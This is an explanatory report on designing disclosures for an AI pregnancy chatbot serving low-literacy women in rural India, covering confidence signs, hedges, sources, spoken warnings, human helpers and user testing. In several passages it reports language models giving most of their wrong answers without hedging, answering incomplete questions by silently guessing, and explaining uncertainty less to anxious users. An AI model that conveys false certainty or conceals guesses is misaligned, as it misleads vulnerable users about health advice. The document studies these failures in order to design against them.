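A warning about medicines applies to every answer about medicines, including the correct ones. To help the wife decide which answers to check, the pregnancy chatbot would have to show doubt about only some of them. Such a sign of doubt is called a factuality indicator, and each type requires different things from the software and the user.

| Method | What the software must do | What the user must do |
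|---|---|---|
| Hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but" | Hedge more often when it is wrong than when it is right | Notice the phrase and judge how much doubt it expresses |
| High or low label | Sort answers into two groups that differ in accuracy | Know what "high" refers to |
| Percentage | Get the number roughly right | Understand percentages and know what this one measures |
| Highlighted words | Find the doubtful part of the answer | Read the answer and know why some words stand out |
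| Source | Find a real source that supports the answer | Open it, read it and decide whether to believe it |
| Explanation | Give the real grounds for the answer | Follow the reasoning and spot a fault in it |
| Declining, or asking a question back | Recognise that it can't answer well | Supply the missing detail or ask someone else |

### How software measures its own doubt

The company can measure a model's confidence by the likelihoods of the words it chose. It can also put the same question to the model ten times and count how often the answers agree. If the model answers "at birth" eight times and "at nine months" twice, the software could report 80% confidence. The company can also ask the model to state a percentage or express its doubt in words. None of these methods checks the answer against the facts, so a model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it ten times out of ten.

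A confidence measure is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared these measures on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages, including Hindi. Word likelihoods were the best calibrated, followed by repeated answers and then hedges. The percentages that models gave for their own answers were the worst calibrated, although they look the most exact. Calibration was also better in English than in the other languages, so a percentage that a model gives for its own Hindi answer deserves little trust.

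Models may also explain probabilities less often when people most need to know them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a case was severe or the user sounded anxious. If that is still true, a chatbot would tell the wife less about how uncertain its answer is when she is frightened by bleeding than when she asks about diet.

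### Hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on hedging, in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from an invented AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. When some of the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but it seems", people agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "There is uncertainty, but it seems" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. People seem to have improved because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some.

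The researchers had hedged right and wrong answers alike, so people couldn't tell from a hedge whether an answer was wrong. People probably did better because the hedges prompted them to look things up, which they were allowed to do. The wife can't search the web at night and read the results, so the same phrase may only leave her unsure.

A hedge may express more or less doubt once it is translated. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers to mark the range of confidence each phrase suggested. Hindi speakers gave the widest ranges of any group, averaging 29 percentage points. They and the Italian speakers also heard more confidence than other groups did in the phrases meant to express the least. Only seven Hindi speakers gave usable ratings, and all of them could read, but the result is a reason to test a Hindi hedge rather than rely on a translation of an English one.

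Models also need to hedge on the answers most likely to be wrong, and by default they mostly don't. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) warned that models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty, which can lead people to rely too much on wrong answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models that anyone can download 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), so a hedge was some warning of an error, but its absence didn't make an answer reliable.

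### High, low and 85%

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026), the largest study of these signs, recruited 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person spent at least 30 seconds looking at a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

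One group saw no sign of confidence. The others saw one of five designs:

- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same message in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing the answer's sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, such as a claim that plant experts agree

People rated the accuracy of answers from 1 to 5. Answers with a high-confidence sign averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence sign averaged 3.62. The difference is the same as if about one person in seven had given a rating one point higher. Even answers with a low-confidence sign averaged above the scale's midpoint of 3.

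Across the whole experiment, people rated correct answers only slightly higher than wrong ones, with averages of 3.78 and 3.63. A high- or low-confidence sign shifted their opinion about as much as the answer's correctness did, so a wrong answer with a high-confidence sign could easily look as good as a right answer with a low-confidence one.

Participants trusted percentages least and the simple high or low labels most, with source icons a close second. These differences were also small. Before the experiment, the researchers had interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29, most of whom preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. Stated preferences were therefore a poor guide to which design people would trust. Lower trust isn't necessarily a fault, since many of the answers were wrong, but the experiment can't show whether any design led to better decisions, because nobody had to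 act on an answer.

The researchers then told everyone whether the answer was correct. After that, the answer's correctness had a very large effect on trust, and the type of sign no longer had a clear one. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence sign and 0.41 points among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious signs may be safer. But chatbot users often never learn whether an answer was right, so the wife's first impression may be the only one she forms.

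People rated medical answers as less accurate than other answers, whichever confidence sign they saw. Warren and colleagues also suggest that the signs had less effect on medical answers, but their analysis of the accuracy ratings found no significant difference in that effect between topics.

The interviews revealed a further problem, which is that people disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some changed their interpretation during the conversation. Suppose the chatbot tells the wife that it is 85% confident that a food is safe in pregnancy:

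| What she takes "85% confident" to mean | What she may conclude |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | About 15 in 100 such answers are wrong, so an important one needs checking |
| Most sources agree | Many people have said this, so it is probably true |
| The chatbot has already checked | She has no need to check |

One interviewee took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and saw no need to check the answer herself. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but all eight people used AI at least weekly, so newcomers are unlikely to find the word "confidence" any clearer.

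In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% thought it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice. But asking the chatbot to rate its confidence was one of the least common ways they checked answers.

### Highlighting, sources and explanations

Highlighting is meant to show people which part of an answer is doubtful. The trial in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* also tested red and pink marks on the words the model had been less sure of choosing. On logic questions, the marks helped people resist wrong advice. People who saw them also followed less of the right advice, though that drop could have been due to chance. On a task of estimating the number of beans in a jar, people who saw the marks were significantly less likely to adopt the AI's estimate almost completely when doing so would have helped them.

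People can also easily misunderstand the marks. A model can give "about" and "roughly" similar probabilities even when it gives the number that follows a very high one. It can also give a high probability to a wrong number.

A newer experiment found that highlighting doubtful words can even increase agreement with the AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American graduates eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. People who saw doubtful words highlighted agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no sign of doubt. Those who saw the highlighting may have taken the unmarked words as confirmed.

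Another group saw a diagram showing the level of doubt for each step in the reasoning. They clicked a link to a source on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% among people who saw no sign of doubt, and they also searched the web less. The diagram may have made them think the answer had already been checked. None of the designs made people's answers more accurate.

Sources give people something outside the chatbot to check. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the chatbot's answers, though they still followed some wrong ones. Their interviewees valued sources but said they might not open them when in a hurry, and some had followed links to websites that didn't exist. A link doesn't help someone who can't read. The name of a source she knows, such as the government's vaccine schedule, is more useful because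 she can repeat it to an ASHA (a community health worker in India).

An explanation that contradicts itself can alert the user to a mistake. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. This doesn't help if the user misses the contradiction, or if the chatbot gives a consistent explanation for a wrong answer.

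### A jaundice app in Uttar Pradesh

The people in those experiments could read the explanations and knew roughly what AI was. For *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, most of whom had never heard of AI. Each woman tried a mock-up of an app for detecting jaundice, a condition that turns a newborn's skin yellow. She photographed a yellow baby doll, and the app displayed a prepared result, such as "severe", with pictures to explain it. The pictures imitated LIME and SHAP, two methods that developers use to show which parts of an image influenced an AI system's result.

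The women thought the highlighted areas were the parts of the baby that had jaundice. They knew that jaundice affects the whole body, but the pictures led them to overlook this. They also read the colours as they would on a health poster, with green for safe, yellow for a warning and red for danger. Only one of the 35 could make good use of the colour scale.

Confidence levels caused even more confusion. In one version, three pictures showed the possible results with 95%, 3% and 2% confidence. One woman ignored the percent sign and took 95 for a body temperature in Fahrenheit, but couldn't make sense of the 3 and 2. When the researchers used the largest picture for the most likely result instead, several women thought the pictures showed children of different ages.

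Many of the women treated the result as final. "A machine can never be wrong," one of them said. When an explanation contradicted what they knew about jaundice, they doubted their own knowledge instead of the app. Most already trusted the result, and the explanations strengthened that trust. A company that adds explanations to make users more careful could therefore make them less careful.

The women still wanted explanations, both to learn from them and to show families that the app hadn't produced its result at random. They also wanted to hear which symptoms pointed to jaundice, a simpler explanation than a map of what influenced the software. Replacing the colours with plain outlines helped a few of them. The study used methods designed for engineers, so a short spoken explanation such as "yellow feet can be a sign of severe jaundice" might still work.

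The closest Hindi word Okolo and colleagues found for "predicted", *bhavishyavani*, also means "prophecy". One woman took it to mean that the app's result was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real diagnosis. Okolo and colleagues present this as a translation problem, but her misunderstanding was helpful because it came close to what a sign of doubt should tell people.

### Asking a question back or declining to answer

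If the wife asks, "Can I take this tablet?", the chatbot should ask which tablet she means. Sadi and colleagues tested whether models ask for missing information by removing essential details from questions. For example, they shortened a question about Geronimo's tribe to "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer only 33.7% of the time. They answered the rest and got 52.0% of those answers wrong, compared with 39.1% when the question was complete. They rarely mentioned that they had guessed what the question was about.

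Answering a question from the chatbot requires no reading and no understanding of probability, so this method suits the wife better than most of the others. The company can also have the software ask for the name of a medicine every time, instead of relying on the model to detect that something is missing.

Declining to answer avoids errors but also withholds correct answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested a milder version, in which the AI gave its reasoning but left people to work out the answer. They were better at resisting wrong advice but took longer, and on a bean-counting task they also ignored more of the useful advice. Someone who asks whether a fever is dangerous should not have to work out the answer from hints.

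### What a flag on an answer means

Suppose the pregnancy chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. Its software adds a spoken sign of doubt, or flag, to 25 answers, of which 7 are wrong and 18 are right.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 7 | 25 | 28% |
| Not flagged | 72 | 3 | 75 | 4% |
| All answers | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |

The flag is useful because a flagged answer is seven times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. But 18 of the 25 flagged answers are correct. If the flag is worded "this is wrong", a user who believes it will avoid 7 mistakes but also reject those 18 correct answers, some of which may matter to their health. The wording "check this" is better because it is reasonable advice for all 25.

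The wording also affects her calibrated trust, which is the share of right answers she follows minus the share of wrong answers she follows. If she rejects every flagged answer and follows the rest, she follows 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, for a score of 50 points. If she checks every flagged answer and always finds out whether it is right, she follows all the right answers and still 30% of the wrong ones, for a score of 70 points. In both cases, she follows the three wrong answers that have no flag, so the company must never suggest that an answer without a flag is safe.

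A small part of *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how flagging doubt might go wrong. When an AI hedged on correct statements, people accepted 49% of them, compared with 87% in a comparison condition. They also accepted slightly more of the errors that had no hedge, 62% compared with 56%. These differences weren't statistically significant, so they are only a hint.

The flag in the example is also better than the hedges models produce on their own. In Sadi and colleagues' test, models hedged on about 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. At those rates, a chatbot that got 10 of 100 answers wrong would hedge on two or three of the wrong answers and about ten of the right ones. About 20% of its hedged answers would be wrong, compared with about 9% of its unhedged answers.

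A flag can become less useful as the chatbot improves. Suppose the chatbot gets only 2 answers in 100 wrong, while the flag still marks 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The flag would then mark about 21 answers in 100, and only about one in 15 of those would be wrong. Nearly every time the wife checked a marked answer, she would find that the chatbot had been right, and she might reasonably stop checking. The company would have to adjust the flag each time it changed the model.

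### When checking takes a day

Checking 25 answers is a nuisance if the ASHA lives next door. But if the nearest person who knows the answer is at a clinic a day's journey away, the wife would spend 25 days travelling to catch 7 mistakes, and on the other 18 days she would only learn that the chatbot had been right.

Whether a trip is worthwhile depends on the harm a wrong answer could do. Suppose each trip costs 400 rupees in fares and lost wages, an invented figure. Since 28% of flagged answers are wrong, checking one saves her money on average only if acting on a mistake would cost her more than about 1,430 rupees (400 divided by 0.28). For unflagged answers, 4% of which are wrong, the threshold is 10,000 rupees (400 divided by 0.04). A flagged answer about which fruit to buy therefore isn't worth the journey, while an answer about a drug that could harm the baby is worth checking even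 without a flag.

Rupees are a crude measure of harm to health, and the sum is based on the assumption that the clinic is always right and that waiting does no damage. Waiting can be the greater danger. If the chatbot correctly tells a woman with a severe headache to go to hospital, she could lose hours she needs because of a flag saying "check this first". The company should never flag advice to get urgent care.

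Checking an answer is also hardest for families who live far from a clinic and lose a day's pay to get there. If many of them ask the same question and the chatbot's answer is doubtful, the company can have a doctor check the answer once and use it for everyone. Flagging an answer as doubtful makes more sense for unusual questions, and in places where someone nearby can answer them.

### A spoken flag for the pregnancy chatbot

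The chatbot already tells the wife to ask an ASHA before she starts or stops a medicine, so a flag would mainly help with other subjects, such as food or sleep. In English, it could be:

> Check this answer with an ASHA before you change anything.

The line contains no percentage and avoids the word "confidence". It also tells her to carry on as before in the meantime. Doctors would have to decide when that is unsafe, for example if she has been eating something harmful, and write a different line for those cases. The flag should come before the advice, like the label on a recording.

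Kim and colleagues' results favour "I'm not sure" over impersonal wording, although a chatbot that calls itself "I" sounds more like a person. In Hindi, the usual way to say "I don't know for sure" begins with *mujhe* ("to me") and doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, which makes the first person easier to use. The company could test that phrase against the line above with women who have never used a chatbot, and compare how many right and wrong answers they follow with each.

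Before using either version, the company should test how many mistakes the flag catches on questions in spoken Hindi. If it misses seven or eight of every ten, as the models' own hedges would, the company should leave the flag out and keep the fixed line about medicines.

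## Using speech, pictures, local languages and human helpers

The pregnancy chatbot's opening message now covers who is answering, where the service fails and what information it keeps. In English, it is ten sentences and 89 words long. The wife has to follow it as the recording plays, without being able to go over it at her own pace as a reader could. The company can divide the recording into shorter parts, add pictures, use more familiar words or have a person explain the message.

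### Speech

Speech works far better than text for people who can't read, though it still fails some of them. In *Designing Mobile Interfaces for Novice and Low-Literacy Users*, Medhi, Patnaik and colleagues (2011) asked 58 adults in Bangalore who read little or nothing to each send 400 rupees to a sibling using one version of a mock-up banking service.

| Version | Finished the task | Average time | Average number of prompts from the researcher |
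|---|---|---|---|
| Written menus | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Spoken menus | 13 of 18 | 5.2 minutes | 4 |
| Drawings with a recorded voice | 20 of 20 | 13 minutes | 14 |

The times and prompts cover only the people who finished. Some of those who failed with the spoken menus didn't know the banking terms. Others answered the recording with "Yes Sir", as if they were talking to a person. All 7 people who had used an automated phone service before finished the task, compared with 6 of the other 11. The group with drawings did best, but the drawings may not be the only reason, because that group also watched a video about mobile banking, while the others only heard an explanation.

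Half a minute is a long time to listen. In *EgoVoice* (2026), a test of voice assistants that guide people through a task, a human instructor spoke 8.3 words at a time on average, while a commercial model, gpt-realtime-2, spoke 51.6. The wordier assistants tended to still be talking when the person moved on. A notice can't be as short as an instructor's prompt, but the company could send the opening as three voice messages of about ten seconds each. The wife could then replay one without searching a longer recording. Some listeners will stop after the first message, so it should contain the most important facts, which are who is answering and when to go straight to hospital.

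She should also be able to ask for the message again, because it may not stay on the phone. Many health workers who used *ASHABot* liked being able to go back to old messages but regularly cleared their chats because their phones ran out of storage.

On a live call, the wife may talk over the message. *SpokenUS* (2026) cites a 2015 estimate that people interrupt up to 25% of a spoken system's replies. They do it to correct a mistake, to ask what something means or because they have heard enough. If she asks what a fit is, the chatbot should explain and then finish the warning. If she mentions bleeding, it should stop the message and tell her to go to hospital.

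Current voice services handle interruptions better than pauses. In *IndicFDB*, Roy, Banga and colleagues (2026) played recorded speech in ten languages spoken in India to seven voice systems, though not every system covered every language. In Hindi, OpenAI's GPT Live replied after 0.18 seconds on average, faster than a person, but it cut in during short pauses in 38% of the clips. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live waited through every pause and took 1.4 seconds to reply. Someone who pauses to find the right words, such as a woman trying to describe vaginal discharge, needs the slower system.

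A messaging app avoids this problem because she decides when to send her recording. But she has to hold down a button while she speaks, and even the ASHAs found that unfamiliar. They preferred to dictate text through the phone's keyboard, but dictation is little use to someone who can't check the text it produces.

### Pictures and icons

In *Optimal Audio-Visual Representations for Illiterate Users of Computers*, Medhi, Prasad and Toyama presented 13 health symptoms to 200 people who could not read, using text, drawings, photographs, animations and video, each with and without a voice. Richer formats did not improve understanding overall. A voice generally helped people understand faster, but sound and pictures together could confuse them.

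Simple drawings are a reasonable choice. Medhi and colleagues report from earlier research that people seem to understand hand-drawn pictures better than photographs or icons, and that many who can't read words can read digits. The researchers redrew their own pictures several times after testing them with people from neighbouring communities.

A hospital or an ASHA visiting a home is much easier to draw than "this answer may be wrong" or "we delete our copy within an hour". The company could therefore put one drawing, of a pregnant woman on her way to hospital, beside the first voice message and explain the rest in speech. Everyone who opens the chat would see the same drawing, so it would not reveal anything about what the wife has asked.

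An icon for AI itself is less promising. Google's *All That Sparkles Is AI* reports that the company's sparkle icon successfully signals AI in its products, although people don't always know what kind of AI they are using or what it will do. Someone who has never used those products has had no chance to learn what the icon means. A sparkle might also strengthen the impression that AI is magic.

### Words that people already use

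Many languages have no settled word for these ideas, so translating the message into Hindi is not enough. *Towards Global AI Inclusivity* (2024) notes that texts in other languages often keep the English terms, and argues that local ones would be easier for people outside the field to grasp. But a new local term can be just as unfamiliar. The makers of the educational videos described in *AI Literacy in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) had to coin a Yoruba term for artificial intelligence, joining the word for wisdom to a word for something made locally, usually as a substitute. There is time to explain such a term in a video but not in a ten-second message.

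People may not understand even an established translation if they have never used the thing it names. Medhi and colleagues found that people without bank accounts didn't understand "view last transaction" in their own language. The word "jaundice" was sometimes easier to recognise in English than in Hindi, so the researchers mixed the two languages on forms for health workers.

Everyday meanings can mislead people too:

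| Term | What a newcomer may take it to mean | A phrase to try |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Nothing at all, or a machine that is never wrong | A computer is answering |
| Data | The internet allowance people buy for a phone | Your questions and the answers |
| Memory | Storage space on the phone | What this service keeps about you |

To find better phrases, the company could show the chatbot to a few women without naming it and ask each to describe it to a neighbour. It could then play the most common descriptions to women in another village and ask what they would expect such a service to do. Staff who write formal Hindi all day are poor judges of such phrases. Early users of ASHABot found its Hindi "too pure", and the team switched to a different translation program.

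Software can also garble words that people know well. ASHABot's speech recognition turned *vajan* (weight) into *bhajan* (a devotional song), and a question about a baby's slow breathing into one about a slow mother-in-law. Its translation program once changed "ASHA" to "hope", which is what the word means in Hindi. The pregnancy chatbot repeatedly tells women to ask an ASHA, so the company should record its warnings once, have local women check them and never have software retranslate them.

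### Relatives, agents and help lines

The niece already helps with the phone, and that affects what her aunt hears. *Who Guides Whom?* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi Muslim families, describes people who took a family concern to an AI system, interpreted its reply and acted on that interpretation with their relatives. If the niece asks about iron tablets and reports only that her aunt can stop taking them, the aunt hears neither the exact advice nor the warning. When someone asks on another person's behalf, the chatbot could therefore begin its answer with:

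> Please let her hear this answer herself.

A relative who is good with a phone may still struggle to interpret medical advice. *Designing Beyond Language* (2025) reports on people who help patients with limited English to use American healthcare. One helper said teenagers who had never used a phone before immigrating found phones easy to use. But the helpers agreed that medical information would be difficult even for educated clients.

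Shopkeepers and agents can also teach people to use a service. *Supporting Contraceptive Decision-Making in the Intermediated Pharmacy Setting in Kenya* (2025) describes mobile-money agents in Tanzania who helped owners of basic phones use a new app, and phone shops in India that passed on health videos. It also notes that power relationships affect this help. For example, a woman may not want to discuss her pregnancy with a shopkeeper who knows her husband.

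A help line would instead connect her to a trained stranger. In a second experiment, Medhi and colleagues had 13 literate health workers and hospital staff report patients' symptoms. About 4% of their entries were wrong when they used electronic forms or text messages, compared with 0.45% when they phoned an operator, who made the only mistake by phone. Operators also cost one Indian tuberculosis programme less than programmable phones, but that was in 2008, when such phones were much more expensive. Taking down symptoms is also simpler than explaining why a chatbot's answer may be wrong.

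### Nurse-midwives behind a chatbot

*ASHABot* describes a trial in which nurse-midwives helped answer questions that a chatbot couldn't. Between May and August 2024, 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives used the chatbot for 107 days in the Salumbar district of Rajasthan. Nurse-midwives supervise ASHAs and have 18 months of training, while ASHAs start with three or four weeks. The chatbot searched government manuals and other selected documents, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the answer. If the chatbot found nothing, it replied that it didn't know and passed the ASHA's question to several nurse-midwives. It sent her an answer only after at least three of them agreed.

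A field worker from the non-profit Khushi Baby trained people in small groups for about 15 minutes, warning them that answers might be wrong and advising them to ask a nurse-midwife when in doubt.

Of the 1,761 messages the ASHAs sent, 1,040 were questions that the chatbot suggested and they tapped, 470 were voice messages and 251 were typed. One woman sent almost a third of the messages. The chatbot couldn't answer 264 of the ASHAs' clinical questions.

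The human backup mostly failed. The chatbot sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 requests for help, and they accepted 1,491. Enough of them agreed on an answer for only 19 questions, about one in 14 of those the chatbot passed on. These answers took 59 hours on average, and by then the ASHAs had usually found the answer elsewhere.

The nurse-midwives received nothing for this work. One complained about "silly questions" from experienced ASHAs. Some feared being blamed for a wrong answer, or being embarrassed if others saw they didn't know something. Questions about doses sometimes left out whether the patient was the mother or the baby, and the nurse-midwives had no way to ask. The chatbot thanked them for every reply, even "I do not know".

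The ASHAs came to treat the chatbot as an authority. They tested it on questions they could already answer, and checked it less often as it kept getting them right. Its welcome messages named the state health ministry as a partner, and one ASHA reasoned that "whatever the government says is correct". ASHAs said they would be more inclined to believe the chatbot than their nurse-midwife if the two disagreed. Seeing it admit that it didn't know something also increased their trust.

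Only one of the 18 ASHAs interviewed reported an answer that conflicted with what she knew. In an earlier pilot, Khushi Baby's staff had marked 9 of 299 answers as wrong. At that rate, the ASHAs would have received about 40 wrong answers to clinical questions during the trial. The team had corrected some errors by then, so the true number may be lower, but is unlikely to be zero. A person had given the ASHAs the warning during training, and they had a chance to ask questions, but this apparently didn't lead them to notice such mistakes.

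The warning also missed people who heard answers second-hand. One ASHA played a reply about protecting newborns from heat to 16 or 17 colleagues.

### The work of explaining and checking

Sending users to a helper adds work for someone who may already be busy. One of the 20 ASHAs whom Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) interviewed in southern Rajasthan had visited the same household four or five times to recommend sterilisation. "We are tired of explaining, they just don't understand," she said. She was talking about family planning, but the pregnancy chatbot would send its users to ASHAs like her.

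Nineteen of the 20 had heard of ASHA Saheli, the name ASHABot uses on WhatsApp, but none had used it in the past month. One cited her workload, and another said she didn't have enough money to use WhatsApp for her work.

Checking a chatbot's answers could take an ASHA far more time than explaining the chatbot. As a rough calculation, suppose 20 women in her area use the pregnancy chatbot in a year. Spending ten minutes explaining it to each woman would take a little over three hours. If each woman then asked her to check one answer a week for 30 weeks, at five minutes each, that would take 50 hours, or more than eight of her six-hour working days. The company should pay for those hours as part of the cost of its service.

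Users do this work themselves when nobody else does it. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, most of them young and university-educated. Of the 385 whose answers could be classified, 52% had trouble with language or cultural fit, including chatbots that misunderstood their accent, and 43% had trouble with slow or weak connections. Across the whole sample, 85% checked answers elsewhere, most often on Google. People with connection problems seemed to check slightly less, perhaps because checking also needs a connection, but that difference could be due to chance. The niece or the ASHA has to do the checking for the wife.

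### Helpers who are wrong or know the family

Human helpers make mistakes too. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, each ASHA also took a phone call from an actor posing as a woman who wanted advice. The ASHAs' estimates of recovery time after sterilisation ranged from about eight days to two months, and none mentioned any uncertainty. One told a caller with a nine-month-old baby that another pregnancy would do no harm, but then described the risks correctly in her interview. The calls were unexpected, so the ASHAs might give more careful advice to women they know.

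Checking can replace a right answer with a wrong one. The ASHA who noticed a conflict during the ASHABot trial believed iron tablets should be taken at night after food, but the chatbot recommended the morning, on an empty stomach. Her nurse-midwife agreed with her, and she kept her view, although the researchers considered the chatbot correct. A helper and a chatbot can also make the same mistake. Three of the wrong answers in the pilot came from inconsistencies in government-approved documents, which an ASHA might well have consulted herself.

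Helpers therefore seem better suited to showing women how to use the chatbot, noticing confusion and arranging trips to hospital than to deciding what is medically correct. The advice to ask an ASHA before starting or stopping a medicine is sound only if she can quickly reach a doctor or nurse.

Privacy limits what a helper can do, since asking someone to check an answer reveals the question. But an ASHA can explain the chatbot without hearing anything private, by demonstrating it with a question about vaccine dates and letting the wife ask her own questions later. A help line that doesn't ask for names would let the wife check a sensitive answer without involving anyone local, although the call would appear in the phone's call list.

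### When a spoken line is enough

| Situation | What to use | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Telling her that a computer is answering | A spoken line | It is one fact, and she can replay it |
| Bleeding or another danger sign | A spoken line, immediately | Waiting for a helper could cost her hours |
| A relative asks for her | A spoken line that she hears herself | The relative may change the advice |
| She can't record, replay or delete a message | A person, using a harmless example | She needs to practise on the phone |
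| She wants to start or stop a medicine | A person who can reach a doctor or nurse | A mistake could harm her, and the ASHA may not know |
| The company wants to keep her recordings | A person, in private | She must be able to ask questions and refuse |

If the company can't provide or pay for a person where the table calls for one, it should change the service. It can do without her recordings, and it can decline to advise on medicines.

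## Testing whether a disclosure works

A carefully written warning can still make people's decisions worse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Measures meant to help people follow right answers and reject wrong ones succeeded in seven of the experiments, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. The pregnancy chatbot's lines are still drafts, so the company should test them with women like the wife before anyone depends on them.

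The company needs to check whether women know the words in the warning before it tests whether they follow wrong advice about tablets. Otherwise, if women follow the advice, the company cannot tell whether they ignored the warning or did not know one of its words.

### Checking the words and symbols

The company can start with five or six women who read little and play them the disclosure one line at a time. After each line, the interviewer asks the woman what she heard and what any word she might misunderstand means to her. In the chatbot's opening message, these are probably the Hindi words for "computer", "fit" and "copy". The company then rewrites the line and plays it to new women, because the first group has already learned what it is supposed to mean. It can stop when a round turns up no new misunderstandings.

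Local staff can catch some problems earlier. Before their persona experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues changed "many ASHAs" to "ASHAs in your block" because field staff thought the local phrase would be more persuasive. But staff already know the intended meaning of a message, so their approval doesn't show that a newcomer will understand it.

A drawing needs the same check, first without the voice. The interviewer asks the woman what is happening in the picture and what she would do if it appeared on her phone. She might recognise a pregnant woman on her way to hospital but think the hospital is advertising. Asking "Is this a hospital or a market?" would not reveal that mistake.

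### Asking what people understood

Next, a new group of women hears the whole message once, on the kind of phone they normally use. The interviewer then asks open questions aloud. In the Gambian consent trial, Afolabi and colleagues treated correct answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions only as recall, and used open questions to measure understanding. For the pregnancy chatbot, the questions could be:

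| Question | Answer that shows understanding | Answer that shows a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers when you ask this service something? | A computer | A nurse, or a computer that can't be wrong |
| Your neighbour is bleeding and wants to ask this service. What would you tell her? | Go to hospital at once | Ask the service first |
| The voice tells her to stop her tablets. What should she do? | Ask an ASHA before stopping | Stop, because the voice said so |
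| What else could the service get wrong? | Other things too, such as food | Nothing else |
| Her husband picks up the phone tomorrow. What could he hear? | Her questions and the answers, unless she deletes them | Nothing, because the company deletes everything |

Asking about a neighbour means the woman doesn't have to reveal anything about her own pregnancy, and it feels less like an exam. The interviewer should talk to her alone. Wadhwa and colleagues switched to individual sessions after a pilot in which groups silenced quieter women and pushed others to agree.

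Two people who don't know which version of the message a woman heard should score her answers. The company has to set the pass mark beforehand. A small group is not enough to show that the message has met a high pass mark. If 18 of 20 women know to go straight to hospital, the true share could be from about 70% to 97%. If 90 of 100 do, the range narrows to between 83% and 94%. After scoring, the interviewer corrects whatever the woman got wrong and asks her to explain it again.

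### Why ratings and clicks are not enough

Counting taps on "I agree" or asking users how they liked the message would cost much less, but a tap shows only that somebody touched the screen. On a shared phone, that could be the user's husband.

Choosing a disclosure by user satisfaction can lead a company to reject one that works. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites experiments in which measures that made people think harder reduced overreliance but earned worse ratings. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a fixed reminder helped people tell right advice from wrong on logic questions, but those who saw it rated the advice as less helpful than those who didn't.

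Self-rated confidence is no better a measure. In the same trial, confidence on logic questions rose more when people made the wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than when they made the right one. The risk-card experiment by Zhou and colleagues showed that the people who know least about AI can be the most confident.

### Saying yes to please the interviewer

People also tend to favour whatever they think the interviewer wants, which researchers call courtesy bias. *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured it with 450 men in Bangalore. In the first experiment, an interviewer played the same music clip on two identical phones, said that one of them used her new video player, and asked for an honest opinion. Of the men who preferred one phone, 103 chose hers and 41 chose the other. When a foreign interviewer with a translator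 questioned rickshaw drivers, 35 chose hers and 7 chose the other.

In the second experiment, one clip was obviously blurry. Only 4 of 50 drivers preferred it when the interviewer had no link to either clip, but 27 of 50 preferred it when the foreign interviewer presented it as hers, and 18 of 50 when a local interviewer did the same. Many participants gave detailed reasons for their preferences. When comparing two identical clips, one student praised the smoother picture on the interviewer's phone. Dell and colleagues concluded that such participants seemed to believe what they said and weren't just being polite. Asking them to be honest therefore doesn't solve the problem.

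All the participants were men and both interviewers were women, so the bias could be larger or smaller among pregnant women. The effect can also go in the opposite direction. Dell and colleagues mention research in Kenya in which people admitted lying to interviewers they didn't know because they distrusted the interviewers' motives.

For the pregnancy chatbot, the interviewer should speak the local dialect but not belong to the woman's village or work for the company. She shouldn't be an ASHA either, since a woman may promise to ask an ASHA simply because one is sitting in front of her. The interviewer should ask a question with no obvious polite answer, such as "What should your neighbour do?", because it is hard to answer "Did you understand?" politely with anything but yes.

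### Testing what people do

A woman can answer every question about the message correctly and still follow bad advice from the chatbot. To test how the message affects decisions, the company should randomly assign women to different versions of it, or to no message, then play each woman a mix of right and wrong chatbot answers and ask what she would do after each one.

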